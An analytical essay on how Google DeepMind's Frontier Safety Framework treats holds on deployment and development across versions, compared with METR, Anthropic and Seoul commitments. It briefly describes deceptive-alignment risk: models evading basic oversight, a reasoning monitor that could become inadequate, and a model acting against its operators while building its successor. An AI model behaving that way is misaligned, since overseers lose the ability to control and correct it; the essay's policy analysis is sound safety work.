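# Response Plans and Holds on Development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

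## What the framework is and what a hold would stop

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable AI models. In it, the laboratory, which builds Google's Gemini models, names the capabilities it would regard as dangerous, describes how it tests for them, and explains what it will do when a model comes close to having them. It might strengthen its defences against theft, or release the model with extra safeguards. It might also impose a hold, which means stopping work on the model or keeping it from users until a stated condition is met. Google's commitment to holds has changed from one version of the framework to the next.

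### Where the idea came from

Several AI developers publish documents of this type, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". The basic idea is that a developer states in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous for its current protections. It then promises to test for those capabilities as its models improve, and to continue only if its protections are strong enough for what the tests find.

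METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) set out the idea in general form. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think the worry is premature, because development would halt if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue otherwise. METR acknowledged that this works only if the tests are accurate enough, and it did not expect voluntary promises to contain the risks without regulation.

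A week earlier, on 19 September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had brought into effect the first such policy from any company, drawing on METR's advice (Anthropic, 2023). The UK government took up the idea on 27 October, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for leading developers, and that practice included preparing to pause. Google DeepMind was one of six companies that published safety policies at the government's request that autumn, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

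Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, and a footnote in it refers to METR, Anthropic, the UK government and OpenAI. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar protocols. Twelve such policies had been published by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### From threat model to decision

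The framework is easiest to follow through one example, so this section uses help with cyberattacks. It uses the terms in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which includes a glossary, though most of the terms predate that version.

Google begins with a threat model, an account of how somebody could use a model to cause severe harm. In the cyber case, attackers use a model to help disable a power grid or break into a government network. People already carry out such attacks, but they need skill, time and money. The concern in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was that if a model makes severe attacks much cheaper for fairly well-resourced groups, the attacks may become much more frequent.

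Google works back from the threat model to the minimum capabilities a model would need for the harm to occur. This is the critical capability level (CCL), the level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the current cyber CCL, "Cyber uplift level 1", if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. There are also CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for the acceleration or automation of AI research.

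A critical capability level describes what a model could do without safeguards, so a model that reaches the level can still be safe enough to release once Google has added them. Because the level is described in words, a test score alone can't determine whether a model has reached it, and somebody at Google has to judge.

Version 3.1 also has tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google's post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) explained them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that might evade human oversight, but none covers cyber risks.

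Google runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a critical capability level. In a cyber evaluation, for example, the model might have to find and exploit weaknesses in a practice network. Google tries to give the model the tools and computing power a real attacker might add, because a model tested without them can look weaker than the system somebody will later build around it. It assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and assesses later versions if they are materially more capable.

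Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, so a model might pass a critical capability level between tests. It therefore sets a lower alert threshold, which suggests that the model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. In 2024 Google DeepMind planned to test at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, data and algorithmic progress, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The buffer had to be wide enough to cover the growth between those tests. Faster progress calls for more frequent tests or a lower threshold.

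Reaching an alert threshold is a warning, and a model may do so while still some way short of the critical level. Google then assesses how near the model is to that level and how much risk it poses, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. For most models the plan consists mainly of mitigations. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may only reset the alert threshold. A hold would apply in the hard case, when a model has reached the alert threshold but the mitigations it would need are not ready.

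When a model has reached a critical capability level, Google prepares a safety case, a written argument, open to assessment, that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For a model with strong cyber skills, the argument could rest on how reliably the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it, how many people will have access, and what other companies' models already offer. Under version 3.1, Google releases the model externally only after what Google DeepMind calls "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable.

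In practice, the process is less orderly than this chain. Google applies many safeguards throughout training, well before a model comes near any threshold. For AI research, it may rely on its own experience of how much its models speed up the work, as well as on test results.

### Why security comes before release

Google divides its mitigations into two categories. Deployment mitigations keep people from using a dangerous capability once the model is in service. In the cyber example, they include training the model to refuse requests for attack code, monitoring conversations, suspending accounts and verifying certain users' identities. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, because anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

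Deployment mitigations work only while Google keeps the model's weights secure. A thief who copies the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and Google can't monitor the conversations or close the thief's account. Google DeepMind gave this reason for security mitigations in 2024 and has repeated it in each version of the framework since. METR has made the same point about developers in general.

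A model can therefore be dangerous before release. Once a training run produces weights with a critical capability, they are worth stealing, even if no customer ever uses the model. Anthropic built its 2023 policy on the distinction between deployment risks, which come from using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. It used containment measures to decide when it could safely train. The UK Government also warned that possessing some models may be dangerous whether or not anyone deploys them.

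Google grades the security of its model weights on a scale from the research institute RAND. For the cyber critical capability level, version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+". This adds measures to RAND's second level, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and a response team on call around the clock, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Version 3.1 recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. Higher levels are more expensive and slow work down, and Google DeepMind judged them unwarranted for cyber, partly because defenders can automate too. When the framework was launched, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that stronger mitigations may slow innovation and narrow access.

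### What a hold can stop

A hold could apply to any of three activities, and they leave quite different risks in place.

External deployment means releasing a model to anyone outside Google, whether the general public or a handful of trusted testers, though Google treats small private trials as lower risk. If Google held back external deployment of a model with dangerous cyber skills, outside attackers could not simply log in and use it, but Google's staff still could, and the weights would remain on Google's computers.

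Internal deployment is use by Google's own employees. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with cyber misuse by insiders, so the main worry is models that speed up AI research. Such a model could do harm without being released outside the company, for example by acting against its operators' wishes while helping to build its successor. Flynn and colleagues gave this as a reason for extending safety case reviews to some internal uses.

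Further development means continued training. A hold on it would keep a model from growing more capable and, depending on the wording, might also delay the next model. It would not remove capabilities the model already has, so if the existing weights are dangerous, they need protection whether or not training continues.

In METR's original example, what a developer has to stop depends on which protection it lacks. Suppose a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. A developer that could not prevent users from getting this help would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. A developer that could not protect the weights from theft would have to secure them as well as it could, and build no more models of this kind until its security was good enough.

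Company policies do not always cover halts to both deployment and development. In its 2025 survey, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development. A statement that a company "will pause if necessary" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear whether the company would pause deployment, development or both.

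### Six questions to ask of a hold clause

METR's 2023 proposal had five components that describe a whole policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Six questions are more useful for reading just a clause about holds.

1. What triggers it? The trigger might be a test result, a judgement that the model has reached a critical capability level, or a finding that mitigations are not ready. The UK Government recommended observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. The further a trigger departs from this, the more room a company has to conclude that nothing has happened.

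2. How binding is its verb? Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "we commit to pause". The UK government asked companies to "make preparations" to pause, which a company could do without ever pausing. "Will", "would", "may" and "aim to" all appear in documents of this kind, and an outsider can hold a company to some of them much more easily than to others.

3. What does it stop? It could be external deployment, internal deployment, further development or some combination. Anthropic's clause covered pausing "and/or" delaying, which on its own leaves the choice open, although elsewhere in the policy the company tied training specifically to its containment measures.

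4. What may the company do instead? A clause can offer a substitute for stopping, or an exception. METR itself suggested one: a developer might continue if other developers' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them. But it would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

5. What ends it? Usually a hold lasts until protections are good enough, and then much depends on how anyone would know. For capabilities that could bring about human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit to an indefinite pause, because adequate protection could require scientific advances that nobody can schedule.

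6. Who decides? The people who judge the trigger may also be the people who want to launch the product. The UK government suggested naming individuals accountable for key decisions and letting outsiders verify that a company follows its policy. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) assigned the approval of response plans to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, which sits inside the company.

A clause can be strict in one respect and loose in another. It may use binding language but have a trigger so vague that it never applies, or it may leave the decision to the company but still include a precise condition for starting again.

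Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework, published roughly seven to nine months apart.

| Version | Date of publication |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

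## May 2024: version 1.0 said work "would" be put on hold, or other protocols added

Version 1.0 of the framework was seven pages long, and one sentence dealt with holds. Google DeepMind wrote that a model "may reach evaluation thresholds before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready". In that case, it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or else add other protocols, for example more precise early warning evaluations for the critical capability level in question. These steps were meant to ensure that models would not reach critical capability levels without appropriate security mitigations, and that Google would not deploy models at those levels without appropriate deployment mitigations.

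### What the sentence required of Google

The sentence applies only if a model has passed a set of early warning evaluations and the mitigations it needs are not ready. An outsider could in principle check whether a model had passed, because Google planned to define a specific pass condition for each set of evaluations, though it had not yet done so. Readiness is harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether mitigations "at appropriate levels" are ready without knowing which levels are appropriate, and Google had not yet decided that.

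Google used "would" here, but two paragraphs earlier it had used "will" for a different step, drawing up a response plan. The difference may be only grammatical, since "would" is the usual English for a situation the writer considers remote, and Dragan and colleagues described these risks at the time as beyond the reach of existing models. Either way, readers can tell from "would" what Google expected to do, which they can't tell from the "may" that replaced it in February 2025.

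The phrase "deployment or development" let Google choose which to put on hold, so it could keep a model from the public and continue training it. One of the framework's developers confirmed within days that "deployment" meant external deployment, so a hold on deployment would not have covered use by Google's own staff.

The option of adding protocols instead of holding work weakened the sentence most. Suppose a model reaches the alert threshold in the early warning evaluations for cyberattacks before the safeguards are ready. Google could build and run a more precise test, find that the model is further from the critical level than the first result suggested, and carry on training. It would have done what it said without putting any work on hold. Measuring again can be sensible, because a model well short of danger can set off an alert. But Google gave more precise evaluations only as an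 example of "additional protocols" and set no standard that others had to meet.

Google did not specify who would order a hold or what would end it. Presumably, a hold would last until the missing mitigations were ready.

### Why weak security could stop training

The purpose clause takes back some of this freedom, and its security half takes back more than its deployment half.

A model reaches a critical capability level mainly through training. If a model is close to the level and Google's security is not ready, Google can meet the security condition only by finishing the security work in time or by stopping the training that would bring the model to that level. If the model reaches the level without that security, Google has missed the condition, even if nobody ever uses the model. The security condition therefore implies that Google would sometimes have to stop development.

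The deployment half covers models that already have a critical capability. It prohibits only the deployment of these models without the right safeguards. Google could train such a model, study it and keep improving it for years, provided its security was good enough and it did not release the model.

METR made the same distinction in August 2024, when it compared the three detailed policies that companies had published by then. It tied a halt in training to weak security and a halt in release to the risk of misuse.

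The purpose clause also means that an additional protocol could not replace a hold in every case. A more precise evaluation could postpone a hold or show that it was unnecessary, but it does not keep the model from improving. If the new test shows that the model is still far from the critical level, Google can continue. If it confirms that the model is about to reach that level before security is ready, Google has to stop training unless it can find another way to keep the model below it.

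That is about the strictest reading the sentence allows, and it still depends on the word "appropriate", which Google used in both halves of the clause and did not define. A company that judges its existing security appropriate has no reason to put work on hold.

### The sixfold safety buffer

Whether a hold comes in time depends on how often Google tests. Google was only "aiming to" test after every sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of fine-tuning. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run, can improve the model without adding much compute, which is a reason to count it in months.

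The interval between tests determines how low the alert threshold must be. If a model reaches the critical level at an effective compute of *C*, and tests come at every sixfold increase, the threshold must be no higher than *C*/6. For example, if the critical level is at 60 units, the threshold can be at most 10. The table compares the results of Google setting the threshold at 10 and at 20, with tests at 2, 12 and 72 units.

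| Effective compute at the test | Alert set at 10 units | Alert set at 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No alert | No alert |
| 12 | Alert, with the critical level still a fivefold increase away | No alert |
| 72 | Google has already had its warning | Alert, but the model passed the critical level at 60 |

More frequent tests would allow a later alert. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a test at every fourfold increase, which would put the alert in this example at 15 units. OpenAI's called for a test at every twofold increase, which would put it at 30.

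The sixfold rule guarantees at least one test between the alert threshold and the critical level, but it does not guarantee time to prepare. If Google tested at 9.9 units, it would see no alert, and its next test would come at 59.4 units, when the model was almost at the critical level. If security wasn't ready by then, Google would have to stop training at once. Later in 2024, a commenter on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post by the company's safety researchers, asked whether the team was confident that the buffer left enough time for security work, since supply chain security and staff vetting take a long time to set up.

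A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance how much effective compute a model will need to reach the critical level, which the example simply set at 60. Google wrote that it had to be "confident" that a model would pass the evaluations before coming within a sixfold increase of that level, which requires a forecast. Dragan and colleagues pointed to a recent paper by the company's Frontier Safety Team, which described ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, along with predictions from expert forecasters. They said this work could become part of an early warning system in the future, so in May 2024 Google was still working out how to tell where the buffer began.

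### What version 1.0 left open

Google described seven critical capability levels, five levels of security and four levels of deployment mitigation, but left matching the mitigations to the capabilities for "future work". The security levels ran from standard industry controls to a level at which people generally cannot access the weights. The deployment levels ran from ordinary safety training to high confidence that no one could access the dangerous capability.

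This gap mattered because how often holds happen depends on which safeguards each capability requires. If Google judged that a cyber capability needed only the prevailing industry safeguards, it would probably have them ready and would seldom need to stop. But a hold on release might last for years if a capability needed the highest level of deployment safeguards, since Google called the technical options for that level an open research problem.

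The gap was also in tension with Google's own account of responsible capability scaling, which listed preparing mitigation plans "in advance for when such capability levels are attained" as a core component. Google planned to draw up each response plan only after a model had reached the evaluation thresholds. If the buffer worked, the plan would still come before the critical level, but outsiders could not read it beforehand and judge whether Google had followed it.

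Google did not name a person or committee with the power to impose or lift a hold, or to decide that additional protocols were enough. It was "exploring internal policies" for telling relevant bodies when a model met the thresholds, and had not settled how to involve independent third parties. Dragan and colleagues did not mention holds in their announcement. They wrote that a mitigation plan should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which suggests that Google expected to weigh the downsides of any response, presumably including a hold.

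Google also presented the framework as a pilot and aimed to implement it by early 2025. For roughly nine months, the sentence about holds described a procedure that the company was still setting up. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reported in February 2025 that the company had used the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. It also recommended a security level for each critical capability level and assigned a corporate governance body to review safety cases.

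### Whether the sentence was a commitment

Within days of the framework's publication, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had been reviewing several AI companies' safety plans, published a detailed criticism titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024). He wrote that the framework contained no commitments, and he made no exception for the sentence about putting work on hold. He pointed out that Google used the word "aim" a lot and never used "commit".

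Stein-Perlman thought the testing plans were reasonable. His main objection was that Google had not said which safety practices would follow from which test results, so it could have committed to little beyond regular testing. For the same reason, he could not say whether the critical capability levels were too high, although six of the seven seemed to him a very big deal in ordinary terms. He wanted companies to make hard commitments and also describe their expectations, clearly separating the two. He suspected that Google had hurried to publish before the Seoul summit, and had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans.

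Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, answered in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. He explained that "deployment" meant external deployment and that the three-month testing interval was meant to cover models already in service. He wrote that Google would "prefer to try it out for a while and iron out any issues" before making commitments, because the science was young. He said the company was already testing for dangerous capabilities without having promised to, and had published results for Gemini 1.5. He was also glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones they were willing to make. Some other commenters sided with Stein-Perlman, and one doubted that the company could easily make all of its many separate AI projects comply.

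A few months later, the developers conceded in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) that commentators had "accurately" observed that the framework did not include commitments. They gave the same reason as before and added that what mattered was "whether the work is actually done". They considered the tests on Gemini 1.5 enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They also said that matching mitigations to critical capability levels was a high priority.

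This is a fair defence of Google's testing, but it has little bearing on holds. Google had shown that it would run evaluations it had not promised to run. It had not yet had a model that might require it to stop, so there was no record of whether it would. Shah still held a similar view of commitments in December 2025, when he argued in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people working on AI safety should stop seeking commitments and put more effort into expert oversight and practical research.

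One reader of the 2024 post called Google's position "a baseline of zero", arguing that a promise to draw up an unspecified plan is hardly a safety strategy. The reader wanted companies to state exactly what would make them stop. The criticism reasonably describes the response plan, whose contents Google left entirely open. It is too strong if it also covers the sentence about putting work on hold, where Google named two outcomes it meant to prevent.

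METR, which had advised Google on the framework, read the sentence more generously than the framework's own developers did. In August 2024, METR listed the sentence among companies' "commitments to stop deploying and, if necessary, halt development", next to passages from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's wording was much looser than theirs, because it allowed additional protocols as a substitute for stopping and neither of the other passages did. Anthropic promised to pause and to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to. OpenAI wrote that only models with a risk score of "high" or below, after mitigations, "can be developed further", with an exception for work that made a model safer.

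The developers' account, which treats the hold sentence as a statement of intent, is the better guide to what Google meant in 2024. The developers wrote the framework and had no obvious reason to understate how far it bound their employer.

### What Google signed in Seoul

Four days after publishing version 1.0, on 21 May 2024, Google did make a commitment about stopping. It was one of sixteen companies that agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced jointly with South Korea. If no mitigations can keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

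For less extreme cases, the companies agreed to set out processes under which they would develop and deploy models further only if they assessed that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds.

This is firmer than version 1.0 because it uses the verb "commit", it covers development as well as deployment, and a company cannot satisfy it by running more tests. The signatories also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping their promises, which Google had not done in its framework. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe". He added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary promise. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel,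 who had helped lead work on the framework, referred in the same announcement to "important best practices" and did not mention halting.

Version 1.0 was stricter than the Seoul text in one respect. Suppose a model is approaching the cyber critical capability level and its safeguards are six months from completion. Under version 1.0, Google would respond at the alert threshold, before the model became dangerous, because the mitigations were not ready. The absolute refusal in the Seoul text applies only when mitigations *cannot* keep the risk down, and safeguards due in six months arguably can. Until then, the milder rule would apply, under which Google continues only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold.

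Each company also sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". These are meant to mark when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigates it. Google's critical capability levels seem to be the obvious candidates for these thresholds, since the Seoul text allows thresholds based on capabilities, and METR treated version 1.0 as an existing example of what the signatories had promised to publish. But Google had defined those levels by "heightened" risk and did not say when a risk would become intolerable, so it is hard to say which model would oblige Google to stop.

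The signatories could change their approaches as the science developed if they explained the changes publicly. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks. Google already had one, which it replaced with version 2.0 on 4 February 2025.

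## February 2025: version 2.0 said a response plan "may involve" a hold

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 a week before the French summit. Tom Lue argued in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) that a company at the forefront of AI capabilities must also be at the forefront of safety.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added a sentence about holds. If Google assesses that a model has reached an alert threshold and poses risks for which "readily available mitigations" may not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until Google can apply adequate ones.

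When Google DeepMind announced the new version, it listed three key updates: security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment mitigations, and an approach to deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It did not mention the new wording on holds. Google dropped the sentence containing that wording in September 2025.

### How the two sentences differ

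The hold sentence in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had different parts, and Google changed nearly all of them.

| | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 2.0, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model passes early warning evaluations before appropriate mitigations are ready | Google assesses that readily available mitigations may not suffice for a flagged model |
| Verb | "would" | "may involve" |
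| What stops | "further deployment or development" | "deployment or further development" |
| Named alternative | Additional protocols, such as more precise tests | None |
| Purpose | No model reaches a critical capability level without appropriate security, and Google deploys none at that level without appropriate safeguards | None stated |
| End | None stated | When "adequate mitigations can be applied" |

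The verb "may involve" weakens the clause more than any other change. Google had told readers in 2024 to expect either a hold or additional protocols, but in 2025 it said that a hold was possible.

Version 2.0 made the question of a hold less likely to come up in one way and more likely in another. Under version 1.0, unfinished mitigations were enough to raise the question once a model had passed the tests. Under version 2.0, Google first assesses how much risk the model poses. If it concludes that the risk is small, the question doesn't come up, even if none of the planned safeguards is finished. But Google now needs only to doubt its mitigations, since the condition is that they "may not be sufficient". Safeguards that engineers are still building would hardly count as "readily available" either, although Google could count measures that the framework didn't describe.

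Version 2.0 also narrowed the role of extra testing. Under the 2024 framework, when mitigations fell short, Google could run a more precise evaluation instead of putting a hold in place. Version 2.0 named additional assessments only as a response for models that "remain quite distant" from a critical capability level. This is stricter on paper but makes little practical difference, because a plan that "may" involve a hold may equally involve more tests and no hold.

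The loss of the purpose clause matters more for development than for release. Google partly replaced the clause's deployment half with a separate rule about safety cases, but it did not replace the security half, which had implied that Google would sometimes have to stop training.

The end condition is an improvement because it ties the end of a hold to mitigations. Google could not cite the wording to resume work because a set period had run out or a competitor had released something. Read literally, "can be applied" would let a hold end before the mitigations were in place, though Google presumably meant to apply them. The condition has no effect unless Google first decides on a hold.

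### What "may" means in a rule

Department of Justice Canada's *Expressing Permission, Powers or Rights*, guidance for the lawyers who draft Canadian legislation, gives "may" as the word for granting a permission, a power or a right. Such a power generally comes with the discretion not to use it. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), which is for engineers who write internet standards, defines "must" as an absolute requirement, "should" as allowing exceptions only after somebody has understood and carefully weighed the implications, and "may" as "truly optional".

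Version 2.0 did not define "may", but no ordinary sense of the word makes a hold mandatory. It probably expresses possibility, meaning that some response plans could include a hold. It is less likely to grant permission, because a company doesn't need permission from its own policy to stop work on its own product.

A clause like this is almost impossible to break. To show that Google had broken it, a critic would need a case in which the clause called for a hold and Google carried on, but under "may involve" Google complies whether or not it pauses development. "Should" would at least have obliged Google to consider a hold and have reasons for continuing.

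Google used firmer language for the steps around the hold. It "will assess" how close a flagged model is to the critical capability level, and governance bodies "will" review and approve the response plan. Skipping either step would break a commitment, but both happen inside the company, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

The Canadian guidance adds that courts have in many cases inferred, from the purpose and scheme of a law, that a power given by "may" must be used once all the conditions are met. The framework isn't a law, but readers can argue about it in a similar way. The purpose clause in version 1.0 gave them grounds for arguing that Google sometimes had to stop, and version 2.0 gives them much less basis for that argument.

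Other companies were using stronger language at the time. In March 2025 METR collected clauses from published safety policies. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon wrote that it "will not deploy" a model until it had found and implemented appropriate safeguards. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote that further development "must be paused" if it could not achieve the necessary level of security. The purpose clause had implied something close to this for Google.

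Only Google's clause in the collection applied "may" to the halt itself. METR still counted Google among the eight companies with conditions for halting deployment and the seven with conditions for halting development. These counts are a fair guide to which companies had written about halts, but they do not reliably show which had promised to carry one out.

### Six judgements between an alert and the end of a hold

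Under version 2.0, people at Google have to make at least six judgements before a hold can begin and end.

Google DeepMind wrote that it would first define a "specific" alert threshold for its early warning evaluations, but the framework gave no values. It also replaced its 2024 aim of testing at fixed intervals with a plan to test its most powerful models "regularly", and it might test more often if progress was rapid. A flexible schedule can be stricter than a fixed one when models improve quickly, but outsiders can't easily tell when a test is overdue. A hold on development requires someone to notice a problem while the model is still in training, and Google DeepMind planned to assess dangerous capabilities at that stage only "where appropriate".

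Once a model has reached the threshold, Google judges how close it is to the critical capability level, which can be difficult to measure. In version 2.0, a model reached "Cyber uplift level 1" if its help cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Testers can use a practice network to find out which attacks a model can complete, but someone still has to estimate what a real attack on a power grid would cost with and without the model.

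Next, Google decides whether its mitigations are enough. This depends on how much risk it is willing to accept, and Google did not give a figure or description that would settle that. So two careful reviewers could agree on everything the model can do and still disagree about whether the mitigations are enough.

If the mitigations fell short, Google had to choose between a hold and some other response. Version 2.0 gave no criteria for this choice, and its wording did not rule out considering the drawbacks of delay or a competitor's plans.

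As in 2024, the word "or" lets Google choose what to put on hold, so it could halt deployment while training continues. The 2025 wording may be slightly broader, because "further" no longer appears before "deployment" and a hold could therefore include withdrawing a model already in service. Google did not say that it would, and its procedure for models in service mentions updating their safeguards but not taking them offline.

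The hold can end only if someone finds the mitigations adequate, but Google did not assign this decision to anyone. For safeguards against misuse, the review of the safety case would probably determine whether they were adequate. For security, Google could compare its measures with a recommended level, but it could also adjust that level.

Mistakes early in this sequence are harder to correct than later ones. If Google sets an alert threshold too high, a dangerous model may never reach it, and then nobody makes the other five judgements. If Google wrongly decides that its safeguards are adequate, it could still discover the mistake in the periodic reviews it planned, which would use evidence such as attempted misuse.

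### The stricter rule for general release

Google used much firmer language about public release on the page after the hold sentence. Once a model has reached a critical capability level for misuse, its "general availability deployment" takes place "only after the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case adequate. The safety case must address every critical capability level the model has reached.

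The safety-case rule amounts to a hold on general release until somebody approves the model, so the people who want to launch it have to make their case first, whereas the hold sentence lets work continue unless somebody decides to stop it. Outsiders could also recognise some violations of the safety-case rule, for example if Google announced that a model had reached a critical capability level and released it to everyone before any review.

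Google adapted the rule from one of the four levels of deployment mitigation in version 1.0. In 2024 it had not decided which capabilities would need a safety case before release. Version 2.0 was stricter and required one for every misuse level. Google DeepMind explained that "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process".

The older level had called for safeguards that would keep the number of incidents below a preset limit, and for some protection against misuse by staff, such as automated monitoring of large-scale internal use. The 2025 procedure includes neither. Reviewers consider factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse, without a numerical threshold.

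The rule is also limited to general availability, which Google defined in a footnote as public deployment that is intended for production use and comes without "significant user or use restrictions". A release to vetted companies falls outside this definition because Google has restricted who can use the model. A public preview labelled as experimental might fall outside it too, since Google could say that it wasn't intended for production use. Internal use is not public, so Google's own researchers could work with a model at a critical capability level before anyone had reviewed a safety case.

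Some limited access before the review makes sense because testers need to use a model to find out whether its safeguards work, and a safety case written without their results would be weak. But Google set no limit on how many people could have this access, or for how long.

The rule, the strictest in the framework, does not apply to a model that has reached only the alert threshold. Whether it applies depends on Google's judgement of how close the model is to the critical capability level. If Google judges that the model is still short of that level, it can release the model to everyone without a safety case.

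### Security recommendations and a level with no mitigation

Version 1.0 did not specify how much security each capability required. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's security level 2 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and for both of its cyber levels. It recommended level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

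The security levels recommended for cyber and weapons were modest by Google's earlier standards. In 2024, Google had equated the first step above ordinary industry controls with roughly RAND's level 3. Google is more likely to have already reached a lower level, so a gap in security would less often give it a reason to stop development.

Google also addressed its recommendations to the whole industry, as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". It reserved the right to adjust them, for instance if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. It did not say it would stop training a model whose security fell below the recommended level.

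Google DeepMind described security as a collective-action problem. If one company protects its weights but thieves can copy an equally capable model from a competitor, the first company has paid for security that does society little good. This is a reasonable point about theft, but the caveat in version 2.0 is much wider. It says that Google's adoption of "the protocols described in this Framework may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Taken at face value, that includes the safety-case rule, which is otherwise the firmest commitment in the document. Google did not specify which protocols it would keep if its competitors did less.

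For deceptive alignment, Google defined two levels but gave a mitigation for only the first. At "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The mitigation for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model reaches "Instrumental Reasoning Level 2" when this monitoring is no longer adequate, and Google listed mitigations for that level as "Future work".

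The second level for deceptive alignment is the clearest case for a hold in version 2.0. A model can reach this level only if Google's one mitigation is no longer good enough, so the condition for a hold is met almost by definition. The hold would then have to last until researchers invented a better mitigation. Even here, version 2.0 says only that a response plan "may involve" a hold. The safety-case rule does not clearly apply, because it is in the section on misuse. For deceptive alignment, Google wrote only that it expected to follow a similar process in future and that developers "should" prepare safety cases.

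### Who approves a response plan

In version 2.0, Google wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve response plans, and gave three examples.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described two of them. The AGI Safety Council analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it. The Responsibility and Safety Council is an "internal review group" that helps evaluate research and projects against Google's AI principles. Its chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility.

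The third example, the Trust and Compliance Council, belongs to Google as a whole. A council of that name appears in the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to the lead plaintiffs' *Response to June 18 Court Order (ECF No. 90) Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the judge understood that it would assist the risk and compliance committee of Alphabet's board.

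All three councils are internal and have limited independence from the people they oversee. King, for example, helped lead the work on version 2.0, so she knows the document well but isn't an outside check on how Google applies it. The AGI Safety Council also reviews how Google implements the framework, so it could end up reviewing a process that included its own approval of the response plan.

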